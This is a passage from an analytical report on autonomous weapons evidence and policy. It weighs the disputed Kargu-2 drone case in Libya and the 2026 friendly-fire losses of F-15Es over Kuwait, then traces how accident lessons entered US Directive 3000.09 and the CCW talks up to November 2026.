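STM denied that the Kargu-2 attacks autonomously. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, stressed that an operator has to press a button, according to EurAsian Times. But someone also has to activate a fully autonomous weapon, so a button press rules out autonomy only if the operator has already seen the particular target.

İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that such an attack was impossible because the Turkish armed forces had clear procedures for giving the final order (quoted in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*). But the Panel was writing about operations by Libyan government forces, who would not necessarily have been bound by Turkish procedures.

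STM had been keener to advertise the drone's autonomy before the controversy. Aviation Week found an autonomous mode described on STM's website, and Vincent quoted the company's claim that the drone's machine-learning software could engage vehicles and people. STM had a commercial reason to exaggerate the drone's abilities then and a political reason to play them down afterwards. Its marketing is evidence that the drone was designed to recognise targets, but its denial is weak evidence about what users did with it.

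Analysts disagreed about how much to infer from the Panel's report. Kallenborn told Vincent that it "heavily implies" that machine learning was used in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He also noted that rockets and howitzers were firing in the same battle, which would make it hard to attribute any casualty to the drone.

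Some experts doubted that an autonomous attack would have been new. The Panel's table of weapons that reached the government side includes a Harpy, the radar-hunting drone, which is a clearer example of a weapon choosing its own target. Kallenborn replied that the kind of target matters. A Harpy responds to radar signals, which a child walking down a street doesn't give off, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. Kallenborn called how often such software makes that mistake in war "an open question".

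### Which arguments survive without the facts

Stop Killer Robots used the case to argue that technology able to target people without meaningful human control "is here now and is being used without regulation". Other evidence, including STM's marketing, can support the claim that the technology exists. The claim that it is being used, if it rests on Libya, depends on an attack in which the drone selected a person without an operator's approval, and nobody has confirmed one. Unless someone does, the campaign can cite the Kargu-2 as a product advertised for this purpose, but not as a weapon that has targeted people this way.

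Even a confirmed attack would support only some of the arguments for a ban. The Panel described no malfunction and thought the drones had worked well. The laws of war generally allowed attacks on the troops they pursued, even in retreat, unless those troops had surrendered or were too badly hurt to fight. The case would therefore be relevant to the moral objection to machines that select people to kill, but it would not show that such machines are unpredictable.

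Sceptics cite the same case as an example of alarm going beyond the evidence. Their argument holds up well because anyone can compare the Panel's text with the headlines and the shortened quotation. But it concerns how people described the event, and gives no reason to believe that the drone was under human control. The Panel also complained that Turkey, the side with the most information, had not given it detailed answers about arms supplies.

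Kallenborn argues that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a person chose the target. Kallenborn told Vincent that a Kargu-2 in autonomous mode "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Of the arguments based on the incident, this one depends least on knowing which mode the drone was in, and more than five years of uncertainty support it. Wreckage might identify the model but probably wouldn't show who selected the target. Radio monitoring might have picked up a video link, but that would show only that an operator could watch.

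One unresolved case cannot establish how often this happens. The case is unresolved mostly because the Panel lacked access to records. The drone's software settings, mission logs and the operator's recordings might have settled the question if anyone had kept them and shared them. Without such records, a government could deny breaking a rule on human control, but it might also be unable to prove that it had obeyed the rule.

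### The F-15s over Kuwait

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which had fired by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Unlike in the Libyan case, the main event was not in doubt, and Kuwait acknowledged it.

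US Central Command (CENTCOM) did not say what had fired. A commentator in Asia Times assumed it was a ground-based system, listed the Patriot as a possibility, and thought the loss of three aircraft suggested that operators had "shot at anything and everything". The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by EurAsian Times, later reported that three people familiar with initial reports blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, and that a US official said one pilot had launched three missiles. Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time, and one had killed six Americans at a base in Kuwait the day before.

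AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reported that Air & Space Forces Magazine's sources also suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. Those sources and the Journal's may have relied on the same early reports, so the two stories may not be independent. The damage to the aircraft is better corroboration. Air Data News noted that one F-15E seemed to have lost both tails and caught fire at the rear, which would fit a missile from behind. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, TWZ also considered an air-to-air attack plausible based on the damage, but could not confirm the report.

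On 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) mentioned the Journal's story but wrote that the "general consensus" favoured a Patriot as the cause. It recalled the 2003 Patriot shootdowns and linked the new incident to a dispute between the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the AI company Anthropic over fully automated weapons. It conceded that the cause might never be known, yet called the incident a "chilling reminder" of the need to control errors made by machines or people. No evidence had connected AI with the shootdown. The article's argument would be the same whether a pilot, a battery crew or software made the mistake, so the incident adds only publicity to it.

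Investigators have not published an explanation. Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* in late September that public information did not fully account for the misidentification, though specialists who had studied images thought an F/A-18's missile had hit at least one of the jets. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, attributes the loss of the three aircraft to friendly fire, citing only CENTCOM's March announcement. The fighter explanation is therefore more likely, but it is unofficial.

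If this account is right, the case has little to do with autonomous air defence, although faulty identification equipment or a wrong instruction from a command centre might have misled the pilot. It would also complicate Scharre's argument that a person can halt an attack after the first mistake, because a single pilot would have fired on three friendly aircraft, presumably without realising that the first was friendly.

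CENTCOM was quicker to explain a later loss, the crash of a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Two days later, it attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (quoted in CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). The full investigation continues. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that the Pentagon will now use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire". The new term could cover a pilot's mistake, a faulty display or a machine's wrong classification, so readers learn no more about the cause from it than from the old one.

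### A test for citing an incident

Anyone who wants to use an incident as evidence about autonomous weapons could first ask four questions:

1. Did it happen? The attack, the weapon and the harm each need evidence.
2. Was the function autonomous? The answer depends on what the weapon did without a person on that occasion, whatever its maker says it can do.
3. Did autonomy cause the harm? It probably did not if a person with the same information and time would have made the same attack.
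4. Who says so? It matters how the source knows, what interest it has, and whether other reports merely repeat it.

The last question applies to each of the other answers separately. CENTCOM is a good source for the claim that friendly forces shot down the F-15Es, but it has published nothing about why. A source's interest in a claim is a reason for caution, but it does not make the claim wrong. Iranian officials had an obvious motive to blame the F-16's loss on another American aircraft, and they did so before CENTCOM confirmed it.

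The table compares the two unresolved cases with the British Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003.

| Question | Tornado, 2003 | Kargu-2, 2020 | Kuwait, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | Yes | Attacks on retreating troops, yes; harm from a Kargu-2, unconfirmed | Yes |
| Was the function autonomous? | Software classified the aircraft, but the crew decided to fire | Unknown | Unknown; probably not, if a pilot fired |
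| Did autonomy cause the harm? | The software's error contributed | Unknown | No public evidence that it did |
| Who says so? | A British military inquiry | A UN panel that gave no specific source; STM denies it | CENTCOM and Kuwait on friendly fire; unnamed officials on the fighter |

The answers a writer needs depend on the claim. To prove that an autonomous weapon has attacked someone, a writer needs a firm yes to the first two questions. To argue that autonomy makes war more dangerous, the writer also needs a firm yes to the third. To show only that human control is hard to verify, the writer can cite a case in which the second question has no answer.

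An incident that fails part of the test can still be worth mentioning if the wording matches the evidence. For example, it is accurate to write that a UN panel reported that drones able to attack without a data link were used in Libya, but not that an autonomous drone hunted down and killed soldiers there. A large number of news stories does not confirm an incident, since dozens of them may be based on the same two sentences.

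Defenders of autonomous weapons should meet the same standard. Someone who cites the Kuwait incident as proof that human pilots make worse mistakes than machines would have to say that the account of the pilot's role comes from unnamed officials. They would also have to show that a machine with the same information would not have fired.

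## How the lessons entered US policy and international principles

In response to the shootdowns, the Pentagon promised changes to the Aegis displays after 1988, and the Army gave Patriot a setting that requires operators to consent to each engagement after 2003. It is harder to show that the accidents also shaped the general rules governments later wrote for autonomous weapons. A rule may resemble an inquiry's findings because its drafters used them, or because careful engineers would have written the same rule without them.

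### The 2012 directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), it was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. The directive came out two days after *Losing Humanity*, so the Pentagon is very unlikely to have written it in response to that report's call for a ban.

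The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) has two purposes: to assign responsibility for developing and using these weapons, and to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It defines these as the use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. Both Patriot shootdowns fit this definition. The Vincennes shootdown fits if intent refers to the kind of target, since the captain meant to hit that aircraft but did not mean to hit an airliner.

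The directive lists possible causes of failure: human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, enemy actions including hacking, jamming and decoys, and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The shootdowns could illustrate much of this list. The adviser on the Vincennes did not check an altitude, the ship's IFF indicator misled its user, and the Tornado's IFF malfunctioned. The listed enemy actions played no known part in any of the three shootdowns. The list is open-ended but does not include badly chosen requirements, such as Patriot's broad missile criteria.

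The table compares the main requirements of 2012 with what investigators and researchers found.

| Requirement in 2012 | Finding it resembles | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts | Auditors found in 1988 that Aegis crews could roughly predict simulated attacks | Close |
| Displays that trained operators can readily understand | The large screens on the Vincennes could not show whether an aircraft was climbing | Close |
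| Clear procedures for switching functions on and off | An order to "ready" Patriot launchers led to a launch at the F/A-18 | Close |
| Training in the limits of a system's autonomy | Patriot crews had not learned that the software misclassified objects | Close |
| New tests after any change to the system | Mistaken attacks continued in a test of Patriot's revised software | Partial |
| Stopping, or asking an operator, if an attack takes longer than intended | None | None |
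| Protection against tampering and hacking | None | None |

Testing is a less complete remedy than the table may suggest, since the Army already knew of Patriot's problems from tests before 2003.

The directive resembles the lessons drawn from the accidents, but these documents do not prove that the accidents influenced it. The directive does not name any accident. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, comments on the revised version section by section but mentions Aegis and Patriot only to explain which weapons need senior review. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 text and later wrote at length about the Patriot shootdowns, but that paper appeared in 2016, so it is weak evidence of what the group had in mind four years earlier. Influence is still plausible, because the Defense Science Board had publicly summarised the Patriot findings in 2005 and the drafters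 could easily have known about them.

The directive's approval rules suggest that the shootdowns were not its main inspiration. It requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons that use lethal force, once before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts from this approval supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, though the general requirements for design, testing and training still apply. Aegis and Patriot do roughly this job in automatic mode, and someone working mainly from the accident record would more likely have given air defences extra scrutiny. Horowitz defends the exemption by arguing that such defences have existed for decades and that ordinary reviews are sufficient.

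The exemption does not cover weapons that select people as targets. That limit would not have protected anyone in the three shootdowns, because an aircraft counts as an object under these rules, even with 290 people aboard.

Official advice also favoured more autonomy. In the summer of 2012 the Defense Science Board, which had once recommended giving Patriot's operators more control, urged the Pentagon to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", according to FAS, a US research organisation.

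### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect on 25 January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that Horowitz, whose office had rewritten it, called it "not a major policy change".

The reasons for the revision are better documented than the origins of the first version. Horowitz cites advances in AI, the war in Ukraine, widespread misunderstanding of the old text, and a rule that the Pentagon review its directives every ten years. The revision added a requirement that relevant staff be able to audit and explain a weapon's technology. Scharre connects this requirement to the rise of deep learning, a form of machine learning whose results are often hard to explain. Neither Horowitz nor Scharre mentions the shootdowns as a reason for the revision.

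Several additions nevertheless address problems from the Patriot cases. The 2012 text required displays that operators could readily understand. The 2023 text adds the example of a display that shows which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform itself. The tactical director who ordered the launchers to "ready" in 2003 needed that information. Before approving a weapon's development, senior officials must also check that its method of selecting targets accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. Such a check might have led officials to question Patriot's broad criteria for identifying missiles.

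The new version also gives more attention to what happens after a weapon enters service. The military has to monitor changes in the system or its surroundings that could require new tests. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior approval, it has to show that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. A previously approved weapon needs a new senior review if its software, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially. These rules would suit a system like Patriot, whose automatic mode came from a weapon designed for the edge of space but was used in skies full of friendly aircraft. However, Patriot's defensive role would probably exempt it from the senior reviews.

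Other changes loosened the policy. Testing and training once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated, and now have to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will. Minimising failures now means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. This is partly reasonable, since a weapon also has to stop real threats. The directive does not set a number for "acceptable", although it makes an official responsible for overseeing minimum standards of risk and reliability.

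The exemption from senior review also grew. In 2012 it covered only weapons located alongside the people they defended, who, Scharre points out, could physically shut down a malfunctioning weapon. The 2023 version also exempts supervised weapons that defend a base from elsewhere over a network, and those that defend uncrewed vehicles. An operator must still be able to intervene, but perhaps only through a communications link. This goes against one of the better-supported lessons of 2003, when the Air Force could stop further shootdowns because it could still reach the Patriot batteries and withdraw their authority to fire.

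Both versions allow the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review for urgent military need. Under the 2012 version, the three reviewing officials had to request the waiver together, and it could not cover the legal review. Now any one of them can request it, and the waiver paragraph no longer excludes the legal review, although other Pentagon rules still require a legal review. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

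### The belief that a human must be in the loop

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," which people can exercise before the weapon has found a target. Many people think it requires a "human in the loop" for each attack, but that phrase does not appear in the directive, and Horowitz writes that the omission was intentional.

Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile with AI targeting. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile. The missile then finds and attacks an aircraft by itself, and nobody can call it back. In Horowitz's view, the commander and operator exercise the required judgment when they make those two decisions.

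The mistaken belief persists inside the Pentagon. In 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that, according to the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" for autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Horowitz thinks the confusion arises because people use one phrase for both a commander's responsibility for an operation and a person's approval of each target. He worries that the belief discourages the armed forces from developing useful weapons. The belief could also reassure critics that a safeguard exists when it does not.

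### The directive in late 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, which would leave the 2023 text in force.

Much of the debate about the update concerns definitions. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. The 2023 directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover separate software that only recommends targets. The three shootdowns lend some support to the proposal, because in each, errors arose or spread between several machines and people. But a very broad definition could bring so many ordinary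 computer systems under review that officials would have less time for the dangerous ones.

In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that no definition will be enough unless designers build human control into the weapons.

Congress may write some of the policy into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June that would make the existing review process a legal requirement. The bill would also require weapons to allow supervision, intervention and a return to manual control, and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The House version mostly leaves the details to the Pentagon, and Liang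 considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

The Senate bill would also create a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This proposal addresses the weaknesses of the existing accident record more directly than any other US proposal, because it would include incidents that never become widely known. The record alone would not provide error rates. The draft would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that weapons work as anticipated, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

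The Pentagon is reorganising to field such systems faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and for the Pentagon to choose a commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass the legislation.

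The command's approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces rapidly, at large scale and low cost. Many of the systems will be remotely piloted, so the command's name does not mean the Pentagon plans to let all of them choose their own targets. But the mission statement that Vincent quotes does not mention testing or unintended engagements, and Patriot's history suggests that safety problems can go unfixed for a long time when they compete with other priorities.

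### The eleven guiding principles

International talks began more slowly. CCW members held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then created the GGE, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, which are not legally binding and mention no accidents.

Four of the principles concern law and responsibility. International humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, states must ensure accountability through a human chain of command, and states must review whether new weapons are lawful. An accident can show why accountability matters, but the reasons for these principles do not depend on accidents.

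The principle that most closely matches the accident record is that risk assessment and mitigation should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying any such weapon. It does not specify any test or level of risk. Another principle, which members added in 2019 to an earlier list of ten, states that interaction between humans and machines can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure compliance with international law. This is compatible with Lewis's view that people can exercise control long before a weapon fires, though the principle's stated reason is legal.

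Another principle covers hacking, theft by terrorists and the spread of the weapons to other countries, none of which played a part in the shootdowns. The other four are mainly political. They call for considering how the technology could help armed forces obey the law, not describing machines as if they were people, protecting peaceful uses of the technology, and keeping the subject within the CCW.

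### The ICRC's position and the September 2026 text

The ICRC's treaty proposals combine safety and law. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC asked governments to keep draft requirements for realistic testing and for predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons. Although an engineer might cite the Patriot incidents to justify these requirements, the ICRC relies mainly on the legal ban on indiscriminate attacks, because people who cannot anticipate a weapon's effects cannot limit them as the law requires.

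The ICRC proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups or criminals would acquire them. The proposal has little to do with accidents, and the shootdowns provide almost no evidence on any of these points.

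The GGE adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. The table compares the text's main subjects with provisions that governments discussed but left out.

| Subject | Main basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions and restrictions based on humanitarian law | Law | Included |
| Human judgment and control | Law, with support from the accident record | Included |
| Measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life | Safety | Included, without references to design and development |
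| Ability to understand a weapon's use and likely effects | Safety and law | Included |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Safety and law | Removed |
| Responsibility and accountability | Law and ethics | Included |
| Ethical considerations | Ethics | Removed |
| A ban on targeting people | Law and ethics | Missing from the July draft, despite the ICRC's request |

Most of the information about what the text includes comes from the chair's summary, in the United Nations transcript of a meeting the following week. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) is the source for what was removed.

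The wording closest to the accident lessons, on predictability, reliability and traceability, went in and out of the draft that year. Before the March session, some participants complained that it had disappeared, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter that follows the talks. It was back by July and gone again in September. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

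Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but does not say which government was responsible for each removal. The United States may have wanted these four words removed, but it does not reject the ideas. Its own directive requires explainable technology and commits the Pentagon to AI that is traceable and reliable. A government might accept a standard in a policy it can revise or waive, but oppose it in a text that could become a treaty.

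The removal of predictability may matter less than it seems, because the text still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, and an unpredictable weapon would have trouble meeting that requirement. The removal of reliability matters more, because a system that often misclassifies aircraft will keep doing so even if its crew understands the problem.

### The November 2026 review conference

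The GGE recommended that the CCW's review conference endorse its text and decide by consensus what to do next. By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding instrument. According to Human Rights Watch, 70 of them were among the CCW's 128 parties, about 55 percent. By November the number had risen to nearly 100, according to a Swissinfo report excerpted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Under the consensus rule, a few opponents can still block a decision despite a majority that large.

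The conference ended early on 21 November after a night of negotiations. It gave governments two years to work on drafting an instrument, but left open whether the result would be legally binding.

The result is closest to the proposal by Britain, Germany and France to start negotiating without settling the legal form, though no camp got everything it wanted. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would resolve nothing, and had pressed for negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States opposed a mandate for binding rules and had proposed five years of work on a non-binding text. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion, with each state choosing its own methods of human control.

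The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it disappointing and the lowest common denominator. Both assessments are defensible, because governments have moved from listing the elements of an instrument to drafting one, but any state that objects to binding rules can still block them in 2028.

### Whether accident lessons favour regulation over a ban

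Nearly every rule that resembles a lesson from the shootdowns is about how to field a weapon more safely. This is partly because accident investigators usually look for ways to prevent a recurrence in equipment that will stay in service, so Fogarty recommended better displays rather than retiring Aegis. Opponents of a ban can argue that anyone who takes the accident record seriously should want more testing and training, which armed forces can adopt without a treaty.

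Critics noticed this tendency in the first directive. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, wrote that the directive seemed at first glance to be "a stony rejection" of a broad ban, because it presumed that the United States would develop and use autonomous weapons under certain guidelines.

Part of the campaigners' reply is that safety was never their only concern. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to ethical, legal, accountability and security problems. A clearer display does not address the objection that no machine should choose which people to kill. This reply is sound, but by making it campaigners concede that the shootdowns are not the main evidence for a ban.

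Campaigners also want safety procedures to be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to draft wording that would have given less weight to measures to prevent harm throughout a weapon's life than to other provisions. At a February summit on military AI in Spain, Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued that "unenforceable guidelines" were not enough. The Patriot record supports the case for binding procedures more than the case for a complete ban. The Army had test results and a legal requirement for human control before 2003, but neither led it to fix the problems in time. A treaty would not guarantee better compliance, but its rules would be harder to waive or rewrite than those in a Pentagon directive.

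Regulation and prohibition also overlap. A rule that allows a weapon into service only after testers show that its users can anticipate and limit its effects also prohibits any weapon that fails the tests. The accident record supports this kind of conditional prohibition, especially for weapons that nobody can switch off after the first mistake, but it does not support prohibiting supervised defensive weapons that pass demanding tests.

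How much such a rule would prohibit depends on who decides whether a weapon passes. Pentagon officials judge the Pentagon's own weapons and can request a waiver. Russia wants every state to choose its own methods of control. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC want common legal standards, but even under a treaty, governments would probably carry out most tests themselves and keep the results secret.
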